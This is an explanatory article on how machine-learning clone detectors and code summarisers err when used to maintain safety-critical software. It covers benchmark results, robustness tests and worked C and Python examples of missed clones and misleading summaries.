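# Machine-learning code tools in safety-critical software maintenance: how their errors arise, spread and are checked

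## Maintaining safety-critical software, and what learned code tools do in it

Safety-critical software is software that can cause death, injury or serious damage if it fails. It runs aircraft controls, car brakes, railway signals and infusion pumps. It can stay in service for decades, and engineers keep changing it throughout. Some of them now use learned code tools, which analyse source code (the program text that programmers write) with a model trained on data. Two that are directly relevant to maintenance are clone detectors, which check whether two pieces of code are copies or do the same job, and code summarisers, which describe in ordinary language what a piece of code does. Both are sometimes wrong, and an engineer who acts on a wrong answer can introduce a mistake into the program.

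### What maintenance involves

*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical-device software, divides software maintenance by purpose. Corrective maintenance removes errors, perfective maintenance improves performance or makes the code easier to maintain, and adaptive maintenance keeps the software usable when its environment changes. Maintenance has little to do with replacing parts because software does not wear out.

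Maintenance alters code that is already in use, which is risky. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first production and distribution. The figures are old, and they can't be used to calculate the risk per change because they leave out the changes that caused no trouble.

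A change to safety-critical software starts with identifying everything it could affect. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, interviewed 14 engineers at a company whose industrial control system dates from the 1980s and has grown to more than a million lines of code. Developers there must record the possible effects of a change in a change impact analysis before they commit it to the shared code. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, requires this analysis, which must identify the software modules the change affects and the earlier safety activities the team must repeat. The company's template has twelve questions, including which versions contain the problem, which documents need changing and which tests need running. The engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours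 a year on these analyses.

They said they struggled to work out which requirements, documents and test cases a change affected, and none mentioned source code when discussing the major difficulties. This evidence comes from one company some years ago, but it suggests a limit to how much any code tool can help, since a clone detector searches only code.

Next the engineer has to understand the old code. The FDA calls accurate documentation essential because the people who make maintenance changes may not have worked on the original development. But there can also be too much documentation. The three most senior engineers in the study by Borg and colleagues complained of information overload, and one recalled having to "hunt down key people" to learn what depended on what.

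The edit may take minutes, but the team must then show again that the system is safe. Under the FDA guidance, even a small change means checking again whether the software is valid. The developer analyses how far the change reaches and then runs regression tests, which repeat tests the program passed before to catch unintended effects. At the control-system company, the impact analyses also go into the safety case, the documented argument for an external assessor that the system is acceptably safe. So if the search misses a place that needs changing, that code stays unfixed, its tests may not run, and the assessor reads an incomplete analysis.

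### Why a small fault matters more here

A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes when the code runs. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) defines a fault as the cause of a *potential* failure. Programs take different paths for different inputs, so a fault on a rarely taken path can remain for years without causing a failure. The FDA says that software, unlike some hardware, fails without advance warning.

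The same coding error, such as a "less than" sign where "greater than" belongs, can crash a photo editor or make an infusion pump deliver the wrong dose. Restarting the photo editor fixes the crash, but restarting the pump can't undo the dose. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect, because a small local change can disturb distant parts of the program. According to Borg and colleagues, inadequate impact analysis has been among the causes of past accidents and near-accidents.

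### Clones and clone detectors

Programmers copy code, and they also solve the same problem twice without knowing it. Either way they produce a clone pair, two pieces of code that are similar in text or in function. Researchers usually sort clones into four types. Take a small C function that accepts an engine speed only between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, followed by three relatives:

```c
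/* Original */
int rpm_ok(int rpm) {
    if (rpm < 800)  return 0;
    if (rpm > 6000) return 0;
    return 1;
}

/* Type-2: same structure, other names and numbers */
int pressure_ok(int p) {
    if (p < 20)  return 0;
    if (p > 180) return 0;
    return 1;
}

/* Type-3: a statement has gone missing */
int rpm_ok_backup(int rpm) {
    if (rpm > 6000) return 0;
    return 1;
}

/* Type-4: different code, same job */
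int rpm_in_range(int n) {
    return n >= 800 && n <= 6000;
}
```

A Type-1 clone differs from the original only in spacing or comments. A Type-2 clone keeps the structure and changes the names. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) starts from a set of definitions that also allows the numbers to change, while the set Wagner and colleagues use mentions only names. A Type-3 clone, also called an inconsistent clone, has changed, added or removed statements. The inconsistency may be deliberate, or it may result from an incomplete repair, where somebody added the lower limit to one copy and forgot the other, so that the backup function accepts an engine speed of 300. A Type-4 or semantic clone does the same job with differently written code.

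Two pieces of code can be clones and still do different jobs, as the speed check and the pressure check do.

A clone detector takes two pieces of code and returns a verdict (clone or not) or a score. Conventional detectors compute how alike the texts are and report every pair above a threshold. One measure of likeness, which Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, used to sort their test pairs, is the Levenshtein ratio. Split both pieces into tokens (names, numbers, symbols), replace all names by the same placeholder, and count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. With |A| and |B| as the lengths of the two sequences:

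ratio = (max(|A|, |B|) − edits) / max(|A|, |B|)

The original function above has 29 tokens. The pressure check differs from it by two substitutions and scores 27/29, or 0.93. The backup function lacks nine tokens and scores 0.69. The semantic clone, the only one that behaves exactly like the original, needs 16 edits and scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 would catch only the pressure check and miss the semantic clone. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the clone, but also a great deal of unrelated code.

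Learned detectors exist largely to close that gap, though no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code behave alike. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on vast amounts of text and code, can be used as a detector just by prompting it. In one prompt they tested, Zhu and colleagues gave the model two pieces of code and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the two "solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs".

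The obvious maintenance task for such a tool is applying a repair to every copy of the faulty code. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Microsoft in which developers found a piece of code that could corrupt the heap, an area of working memory. A search for clones then turned up three more pieces that could do similar damage. The search looked only for textual copies, so it could have missed a semantic clone with the same weakness.

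### Counting the errors

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is silence about something that is. Counting these together with the true positives (correct reports) gives the usual scores:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reports that are right
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real cases that the tool reports
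- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

Zhu and colleagues tested five LLMs on 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs drawn from Java solutions to programming-competition problems. With its best prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.891 (F1 0.943), so it raised practically no false alarms and missed about 76 of the 700 clones. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1, with a different prompt, reached a recall of 0.997 and a precision of 0.611, so it missed about two clones but wrongly reported some 440 non-clone pairs as clones.

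o3-mini has a much higher F1 score (0.943 against 0.758) and is the better choice for most purposes, but an engineer who must find every copy of a dangerous piece of code might reasonably prefer the other model. A false positive only takes time to dismiss, provided that somebody checks it, whereas a false negative leaves the dangerous code in place without any warning. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, but people doing safety work seldom do. Low precision also causes problems at scale. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 39.71% for CodeT5+ 110M, one of its best models, on a large commercial code base. At that rate about three reports in five are wrong, and people who read wrong reports all day may stop checking them closely.

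### Code summarisers

A summariser takes code and returns a description of it. In maintenance, it is most naturally used in the second stage, when an engineer needs to understand a module before changing it and the module's author left years ago. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of the field, lists documentation, onboarding and maintenance among the uses of summarisation.

The input can be just a program and an instruction to explain it "in plain English", as in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026). One program in the study had a function called `get_min`, which returns the first element of a heap (here a data structure that keeps its smallest element first). GPT-4 correctly said that the function returns the smallest element. When the researchers changed the function to return the last element,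 GPT-4 gave the same description, which was now false but still matched what the function's name and the surrounding code suggested it should do. The newer GPT-5.2 missed far fewer such changes in the same study, but it still missed some.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" apply loosely to code summaries, which can describe behaviour that the code lacks or omit behaviour that it has. Precision and recall are harder to compute for summaries, because a paragraph contains many claims and nobody has a complete list of what it should mention. Summaries also usually come without a score, so readers can judge them only by their fluency, and false sentences can be as fluent as true ones.

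### Learned tools and fixed rules

Safety engineers relied on automatic code checkers long before these tools used machine learning. Conventional static analysis checks code against human-written rules without running it. Some analysers only match patterns in the text, and others trace how values move through the program. Carmakers' suppliers use static analysis to check C code against MISRA, a set of rules for using the language in critical systems.

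Checkers based on fixed rules can also be wrong. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, built pattern-matching checkers for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, with rules such as "test a pointer before using it". Production code written by the company's engineers averaged 2.45 violations of the C coding rules per function, while code from an LLM, Qwen3-32B, averaged 1.22. The researchers do not conclude that the model wrote safer code. Human authors often left out a test because another part of the program already guaranteed the condition, which a pattern matcher cannot detect. The model put tests in everywhere, so the checkers found fewer violations in its code.

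The two kinds of tool differ in how easily their errors can be inspected. An engineer can read the pointer rule, see why it misfires, and predict where it will misfire next. A learned tool's behaviour comes instead from numerical weights fitted to examples, and an engineer can rarely tell from them why a verdict was wrong. The verdict can also change when the input is the same. When Zhu and colleagues submitted the same pairs five times, o3-mini gave the same answer every time on more than 90% of them, while Llama 3.1 changed its answer at least once on 40% or more.

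Learned tools used to be small, specialised models, one for each job. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys 601 papers on twelve programming tasks, including 55 on summarisation and 53 on clone detection. General-purpose LLMs now do many of these jobs. The LLMs that Kitsios and colleagues tested matched purpose-built clone detectors without any training for the task. However, *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that dedicated models still lead at matching code across programming languages.

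Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, find that LLMs have become attractive for almost every task in engineering safety-critical systems. They warn against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. At AUMOVIO, nine developers tried an LLM assistant on live automotive projects for two weeks. More of them named code checking as their most-used function than any other, and they used it on both their own code and the model's.

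### From a model's error to a fault

Suppose an engine maker raises the lowest safe speed from 800 to 900 revolutions per minute. An engineer uses a clone detector to find every copy of the speed check, but the model wrongly scores `rpm_in_range` as unrelated and leaves it off the list. The engineer assumes the list is complete and updates only the functions on it. The program now contains a fault, because `rpm_in_range` still accepts 850. The fault causes a failure only when an engine runs between 800 and 900 while that function is checking its speed.

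The consequences depend on when somebody notices the error, and range from an hour of rework, to a repeated round of tests and a corrected safety case, to a recall. A check could have stopped the error at several points. A plain text search for "800" would have found the forgotten function, and so would a test at 850. Neither relies on the detector, so its mistake would not affect them. Under safety standards, engineers may skip such a check only if the tool has passed qualification, a formal demonstration that its output can be relied on.

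A summariser can lead to a fault in the same way if it describes code incorrectly. The engineer believes the description and bases a change on it, and the fault is then in the new code rather than in a forgotten copy.

Researchers have mostly studied the steps between a model's error and a software failure separately. Zhu and colleagues scored model outputs on competition programs and open-source Java, with no engineer involved. Zinovyeva and colleagues asked engineers how they used and trusted a tool, but did not record whether its code went into the product. Wagner and colleagues traced documented faults to inconsistent code clones in three industrial Java systems, where no learned tool was involved. None of these studies followed a single error through all the steps.

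## How learned clone detectors decide, and where they fail

Specialised clone detectors use a neural network trained on thousands of labelled code pairs, while general-purpose LLMs classify a pair in response to a prompt. The best of both kinds score above 90% on some standard tests. They can do much worse on unfamiliar code, and even recent models can miss a small difference between two similar programs.

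### From code to a score

ASTNN is a specialised detector from 2019 that researchers still use for comparison. Given `rpm_ok`, the engine-speed check shown earlier, and a second function, it works like this:

1. A parser converts each function into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its grammar. In the tree for `rpm_ok`, each `if` is a branch, and the comparison `<` sits below it with `rpm` and `800` as its leaves.
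2. ASTNN cuts each tree into smaller ones, roughly one per statement, because networks of this type learn poorly from very large trees.
3. One network turns each small tree into a vector (a list of numbers). Another runs through these vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and combines them into a single vector for the function.
4. The detector subtracts one function's vector from the other's.
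5. A final layer multiplies each difference by a learned weight and adds up the results. It converts the sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).
6. If the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the verdict is "clone".

A sum of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60 and the verdict "clone", while −0.2 gives 0.45 and "not a clone". Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on as many training pairs as possible. The final layer can't recover any detail that step 3 loses, so if two functions end up with the same vector, it can't distinguish them at any threshold.

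CodeBERT, a Microsoft model pre-trained on code and its documentation, does not use the tree. It splits both functions into tokens, joins them into one sequence with a separator, and produces one vector for the pair. A final layer uses that vector to classify the pair as clones or not. *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues, 2022) gives a length limit of 400 tokens per function. The software cuts off the rest, which affected about 32% of the functions in the benchmark used in the paper. If two long functions differ only after the first 400 tokens, CodeBERT receives identical input for both.

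### Asking an LLM instead

An LLM needs no training on clones. Kitsios and colleagues used a prompt containing a definition of a clone, one example of a clone pair, one example of a non-clone pair, the pair to be judged, and an instruction to explain the reasoning before deciding. In such set-ups, a short program searches the model's text for the verdict.

This arrangement has no threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of the prompt can also shift the balance between precision and recall, in ways that are hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues compared their plain question about identical inputs and outputs with a longer prompt that asks for a similarity rating from 0 to 10, the type of clone and a reasoned answer. Switching to the longer prompt raised the recall of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 0.311 to 0.990 and lowered its precision from 0.995 to 0.787, much as lowering a threshold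 would. But the same change cut the recall of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 0.714 to 0.221. A team that has found a good prompt for one model therefore has to retest it before using it with another.

### Why no detector can always be right

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they behave the same on every input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, which applies to every property of what a program computes except those that all programs have or all lack.

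A small example shows why. Let `run_p` stand for any program that prints nothing and changes nothing outside itself:

```c
int f(void) { return 0; }
int g(void) { run_p(); return 0; }
```

If `run_p` eventually finishes, `f` and `g` both return 0 and are equivalent; otherwise, `g` never returns and they are not equivalent. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. So every detector must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

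Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but many individual pairs are easy. `rpm_ok` takes a single integer, which on a typical machine has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer could try them all. Most of the failures below involve short, ordinary programs and have little to do with the theorem.

### Functionality the model has not met

Researchers usually test a detector by shuffling a collection of labelled pairs and setting some aside. If the collection holds many implementations of the Fibonacci sequence, some end up in the training set and some in the test set. The detector then only has to recognise a functionality (a task that code performs) from its training set.

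An engineer who has found a dangerous piece of code needs a clone detector that works on whatever that code does. BigCloneBench, the most widely used clone benchmark, covers 43 functionalities in Java, and any large program contains far more.

Kitsios and colleagues therefore split the data by functionality. They took 23 functionalities from BigCloneBench, with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each, and tested three specialised detectors: CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which lays the tokens out on a grid and processes them like an image. In one test they held out a single functionality, trained on the other 22, and repeated this for all 23. They also trained on all of the BigCloneBench pairs and tested on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs up answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow, and then did the reverse. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

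| Detector | Familiar functionality | One functionality held out | Trained on BigCloneBench, tested on SemanticCloneBench | Trained on SemanticCloneBench, tested on BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 42.7 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

The average drop was 31 percentage points. The paper reports the largest drop as 48 points, for CodeGrid (from 97.8 to 49.8), but its own figures show that ASTNN dropped 51 points.

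The F1 scores in the sixties are weak, because half of the test pairs were clones. A tool that answered "clone" every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7%. When the researchers moved the detectors from one collection to the other, the detectors' accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) was between 48.7% and 52.1%, about the same as random guessing. Holding out one functionality lowered accuracy less, and CodeBERT was still right on 82.3% of pairs.

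The two collections may also differ in coding style, which could explain some of the loss, but not the drop in the held-out test, which uses only BigCloneBench. The researchers also retrained the detectors on the same balanced data with familiar functionality, and the scores returned to between 92.5% and 97.8%.

In an earlier experiment, Sonnekalb and colleagues trained CodeBERT on part of BigCloneBench and tested it on functionalities from the rest. F1 fell from 94.4% to 49.0%, mostly because recall fell from 95.8% to 32.7%, so the model silently missed about two-thirds of the clones. Precision stayed near 98%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because about 97% of the pairs in the full collection are clones.

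Kitsios and colleagues also gave 404 of the BigCloneBench pairs to three LLMs. F1 fell from 63% to 61% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 64% to 59% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 68% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The average drop was 3 points, far less than the specialised detectors lost.

The LLMs' results were more stable than CodeBERT's, but lower. The best LLM scored 68%, compared with CodeBERT's 85.5% in the held-out test, the nearest equivalent, and its average of 71.5% across all three tests. The LLMs' lower scores had less room to fall. The change they were tested on was also milder, because "unseen" here meant only that the two examples in the prompt came from another functionality. Their pre-training had probably included code for many of the functionalities in the test.

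Measured accuracy also depends on how a benchmark defines a clone. BigCloneBench, which also contains labelling errors, counts two functions as clones if both copy a file, even if one also sends the copy to a server. On OpenJudge, a collection of C programs in which clones solve the same complete problem, the three LLMs reached an F1 of 95% to 99%, though they may have memorised some of the programs. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap. Averaged over four prompts, o3-mini's F1 was 0.52 lower on BigCloneBench than on competition programs with the same spread of textual similarity. The stricter definition, which requires clones to solve the same complete problem, is probably more relevant to an engineer who wants to know whether one function can replace another, and the LLMs look much stronger under it.

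### Training on differences

The remedy that Kitsios and colleagues tried is contrastive learning. Ordinary training rewards a detector for a correct final answer, which it can often reach by recognising functionalities from the training set. Contrastive training works directly on the distance d between the two functions' vectors. With y = 1 for a clone pair and y = 0 for a non-clone pair, the penalty for each pair is, apart from a constant factor:

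penalty = y × d² + (1 − y) × max(0, m − d)²

For clones, the penalty grows with the distance between their vectors, so training pulls the vectors together. Non-clones incur a penalty only when their vectors are closer than a margin m, so training pushes them at least that far apart. The detector then compares new pairs by the angle between their vectors, again with a threshold of 0.5.

This raised F1 on unseen functionality by 9 points on average. ASTNN gained the most, rising from 42.7% to 68.3% when trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on BigCloneBench. When trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, CodeBERT's accuracy rose from a useless 49.8% to a fairly good 84.8%. CodeGrid stayed at 51.3% in that test.

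ASTNN's average in the held-out test fell from 77.3% to 73.6%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers examined 37 file-copying clones that the contrastive version had newly missed and found that 33 would not count as clones under a strict definition. Those 33 were scored as errors because the benchmark's labels use a looser definition.

The equivalent for LLMs is to choose better examples. The prompt includes a clone pair and a non-clone pair that share one piece of code, which highlights what makes one pair a clone and the other not. This improved Llama by 5 points and GPT-4o by 3, but had no significant effect on the DeepSeek model.

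### The same behaviour in different code

Another way to test a detector is to rewrite code without changing what it does. A verdict based on behaviour should stay the same. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* with CloneGen, a program that applies fifteen simple rewrites, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

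One example program in the CloneGen study works out how many banknotes make up an amount of money. ASTNN and two other detectors correctly matched it with a differently written solution. The researchers then renamed a variable, split some constants into sums, reordered two declarations and converted the loops, and all three detectors failed to match the rewritten program with either earlier version. Across the whole experiment, ASTNN missed 40.1% of the rewritten pairs, though it had been more than 95% accurate on the original data. CloneGen searches for combinations of changes that make the detector fail, so ordinary editing should cause fewer misses. Retraining on such pairs helped, but 13.2% of those from CloneGen's strongest search method were still missed.

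Later detectors have the same problem. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on code altered by 51 kinds of rewrite. Specialised detectors had an F1 above 90% in 25 detector-benchmark combinations, and 21 of these lost at least 10 points when all the rewrites were applied together. More edits did not always cause a bigger loss. Two ways of making the same change in the same place could also cause errors on different code pairs, so a detector that passes one such test may fail another.

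Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Suppose clones used to score about 0.9 and non-clones about 0.1, and rewriting the code lowers the clones' scores to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector now misses every clone, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover them all. If the scores of clones and non-clones overlap, no threshold can separate them. Xu and colleagues found both patterns. A maintenance team would have to label some pairs from its own code to tell which pattern it had.

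For LLMs, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built a benchmark called CETBench from Python solutions to competition problems. It uses seven kinds of rewrite, each in a harmless form and a form that breaks the program. A harmless rewrite might reverse the condition of an if-else statement and swap its two branches, while the broken form reverses the condition and leaves the branches where they were. The benchmark applies between one and five rewrites to a pair. These are the percentages of correct verdicts afterwards for four of the six LLMs:

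| Model | Copies with harmless rewrites | Copies with a breaking rewrite | Independently written equivalents with harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98.0 | 0.2 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5 | 90.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 54.8 |

All four models were right on at least 99% of unaltered copies. Mistral 7B scored 98.0% on harmless rewrites, but this is little evidence that it can recognise equivalent code, because it still called copies equivalent after a rewrite had broken one of them. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, caught 93% of the broken copies.

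It has the opposite weakness, recognising barely half of the equivalent programs that different people had written. Rewriting was not the main reason, because it had recognised only 57.1% of the same pairs beforehand. In a search for clones, these errors would mean missed copies. Some of the pairs it rejected may not have been equivalent, though, since the benchmark treats programs as equivalent if they pass the competition's tests, and two such programs can still differ on an untested input.

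### Asking the same question twice

When Zhu and colleagues asked the models each question five times, the least consistent one, Llama 3.1, changed its answer on up to 80% of pairs, depending on the prompt. Its F1 score varied by only about 0.03 between attempts, because answers that went from right to wrong were offset by others that went from wrong to right. A steady F1 score is therefore weak evidence that the answer for a particular pair will stay the same.

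The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, made little difference in most cases. The prompt mattered more for the two small open models.

Newer reasoning models can also be inconsistent. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini 900 pairs of competition programs three times each, and its verdict changed on 162 pairs (18%). A majority vote over repeated runs would reduce this variation, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

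### Two routines that differ at one value

Imagine that a main controller and a backup controller each have their own engine-speed check:

```c
/* Main controller */
int rpm_ok(int rpm) {
    if (rpm < 800)  return 0;
    if (rpm > 6000) return 0;
    return 1;
}

/* Backup controller */
int rpm_ok_b(int rpm) {
    if (rpm <= 800) return 0;
    if (rpm > 6000) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

The main controller accepts a speed of exactly 800 and the backup rejects it. They agree on every other input.

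These two functions have a Levenshtein ratio of 28/29, or 0.97, because only one token out of 29 differs. The true equivalent, `rpm_in_range`, scored only 0.45. Because the equivalent scored lower than the backup check, no threshold can accept the equivalent and reject the backup check.

Calling the pair a clone is defensible. The backup check is a textual copy of `rpm_ok` with one changed statement, which makes it a Type-3 clone, and an engineer looking for every copy would want to see it. But an engineer who takes "clone" to mean "does the same job" could wrongly delete one of the two as a duplicate.

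A learned detector could do better than a text comparison, but only if its training rewards doing so. Collections such as OpenJudge pair solutions to different problems as non-clones. A network can separate these by roughly recognising each program's general task, and the difference between `<` and `<=` rarely affects the classification. When Oza and colleagues trained ASTNN on ordinary pairs, it classified every pair in their test as equivalent. Training it on rewritten pairs, including broken ones, raised its accuracy to only about 51%, with equivalent and non-equivalent pairs weighted equally.

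Other models learn more from such training. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested whether models could tell if one small edit to a program changed its behaviour. Code models trained on pairs of original and edited programs, UniXcoder for Java and CodeT5+ for C, had higher F1 scores than LLMs that relied on a prompt alone. The pairs came from only 19 Java and 18 C programs, so it is unclear how well these results would apply to an engine controller.

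Similarity also misleads LLMs. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to call two non-equivalent programs equivalent when their structure was similar, but overlap in their text had no significant effect. The model wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest.

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a case similar to the engine-speed example. An LLM agent judged two loops equivalent because both stop when the counter `i` reaches the length `len`. The code had a memory-access fault, and a formal verification step found that the loops were not equivalent. The agent had checked where the loops stop but overlooked what happens in memory at that point.

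### What the newest models still miss

Models can make very few errors when programs are short and the changes are obvious. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made up to five edits to introductory Python programs and asked five models whether the behaviour had changed. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right on 99.69% of 4,500 pairs. But the harmful edits were obvious ones, such as swapping plus for minus or `<` for `>`, and none changed `<` to `<=`.

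A model can also reach the correct verdict with a poor understanding of the code. Mistral Small 24B was right on 94.71% of those pairs, but when asked which edit had changed the behaviour, it identified the right one only 54.44% of the time. The strongest models identified it 93% and 97% of the time.

Programs that people wrote independently are harder. Sun and colleagues collected 81 pairs that o4-mini got wrong in at least two of three attempts, and gave them to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models got 19 of them right, and all three models failed on 24.

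The researchers checked 72 of o4-mini's errors by hand and found that 17 were problems with the benchmark's answers, so some of the 24 shared failures may not be real failures either. Of the 55 genuine errors, 21 came from details of execution. In one case, both programs looked for the prime factors of a number, but only one divided out each factor after finding it, which could expose further factors. The model identified the shared method but missed this difference. Another 11 errors came from getting wrong what a language feature or library function does, such as a binary search that may return any one of several equal elements.

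*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, November 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies. The researchers gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with deliberately unfamiliar notation. Every model correctly judged at least 66% of the pairs to be equivalent. The researchers also asked for proofs that software could check, and the share of acceptable proofs on the first attempt ranged from 36% to 94%.

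One pair consists of a program that computes a row of a Mandelbrot image and an optimised version of that program. The original resets two variables at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly classified the programs as equivalent, but its argument included the false claim that the variables match at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In one run they were (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version until the optimised version reset them. With feedback from the checking software, Opus produced a valid proof for this pair, and the two strongest models ended with acceptable proofs for more than 97% of all pairs.

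Every pair in that test was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have had a perfect score for its verdicts. The test therefore can't show how often these models would overlook a `<=` in place of a `<`. Its closest evidence comes from a check on individual steps, in which the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that an automatic solver had shown to be false, or 6.6%.

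## How code summarisers describe code, and where the description departs from behaviour

Code summarisers, most of which are now general-purpose LLMs, base their descriptions on what the code does and on what its names, comments and familiar patterns suggest it is for. When these disagree, a model may describe the apparent purpose instead of the actual behaviour. In the most direct test of this, GPT-4's summaries failed to show about half of the changes that researchers made to short human-written programs, and GPT-5.2's failed to show about one in seven.

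### From code to sentences

In the workflow that *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, the input is a code snippet and a prompt, which may also state what kind of summary the user wants. In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) asked for each Java method's inputs and outputs, its "business purpose" and a detailed account of what it does. A method's code often doesn't reveal its business purpose, so the model has to guess part of it.

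The model splits the input into tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary ends. For a summary with the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on:

P(summary | code) = P(w₁ | code) × P(w₂ | code, w₁) × P(w₃ | code, w₁, w₂) × …

Unless the model also has a tool for running programs, the code never runs during this process.

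The `get_min` method mentioned earlier shows how this can go wrong:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]   # edited version: self.heap[-1]
```

In Python, index 0 is the first element of a list and −1 is the last. For a heap stored as [2, 5, 3, 9, 7], the original method returns 2 and the edited one returns 7. GPT-4 described both as returning the smallest element. A quick trial might not expose the error either, because both versions return the same result for a heap with only one element.

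Suppose the model has already written "This method returns the". The method's name, the word "heap" and many similar methods in the training data all make "smallest" more likely as the next word, and only the index makes "last" more likely. To use invented figures, the edit might raise the probability of "last" from 0.01 to 0.30 and lower that of "smallest" from 0.95 to 0.60. A model set to choose the most probable token would still write "smallest", so the sentence would stay the same despite the large change in probabilities. This is only a sketch of how the error could arise, and nobody has shown that it happened this way inside GPT-4.

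### What names contribute

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much summarisers rely on the names in code by replacing them without changing what the programs do. GPT-4o's summary of a Minesweeper program with its original names identified the game and explained how a player wins. After the names were replaced, GPT-4o gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid without identifying the game.

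The researchers used two collections: ClassEval, which contains Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which contains competition programs whose variables often have one-letter names. GPT-4o scored all the summaries, including its own, for qualities such as faithfulness and coverage of the program's intent. The scores below are out of 100:

| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, replaced names | Competition programs, original names | Competition programs, replaced names |
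|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

A human reader would also lose information without good names, because they are evidence of what a program is for. A line-by-line account of the code can still be entirely accurate without them. But names also affected predictions of a program's output on a given input, where they should not matter. When Le and colleagues tested this task without good names, the share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition programs.

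Reliance on names misleads engineers most when a name is wrong. Maharaj and colleagues used a Java method called `getJobID` that takes a job's name and always returns −1. IBM's Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's number, although the code contains no database access.

Other text in the code can mislead a model in the same way. Khatib and colleagues edited a function that printed customers' wallet balances so that it printed the contents of their shopping carts, but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still described it as printing wallet balances. In the study by Maharaj and colleagues, Llama 3 70B described an input format that appeared only in a commented-out line, while the active code used a different one. Programs that stay in service for decades can accumulate many outdated labels and commented-out lines.

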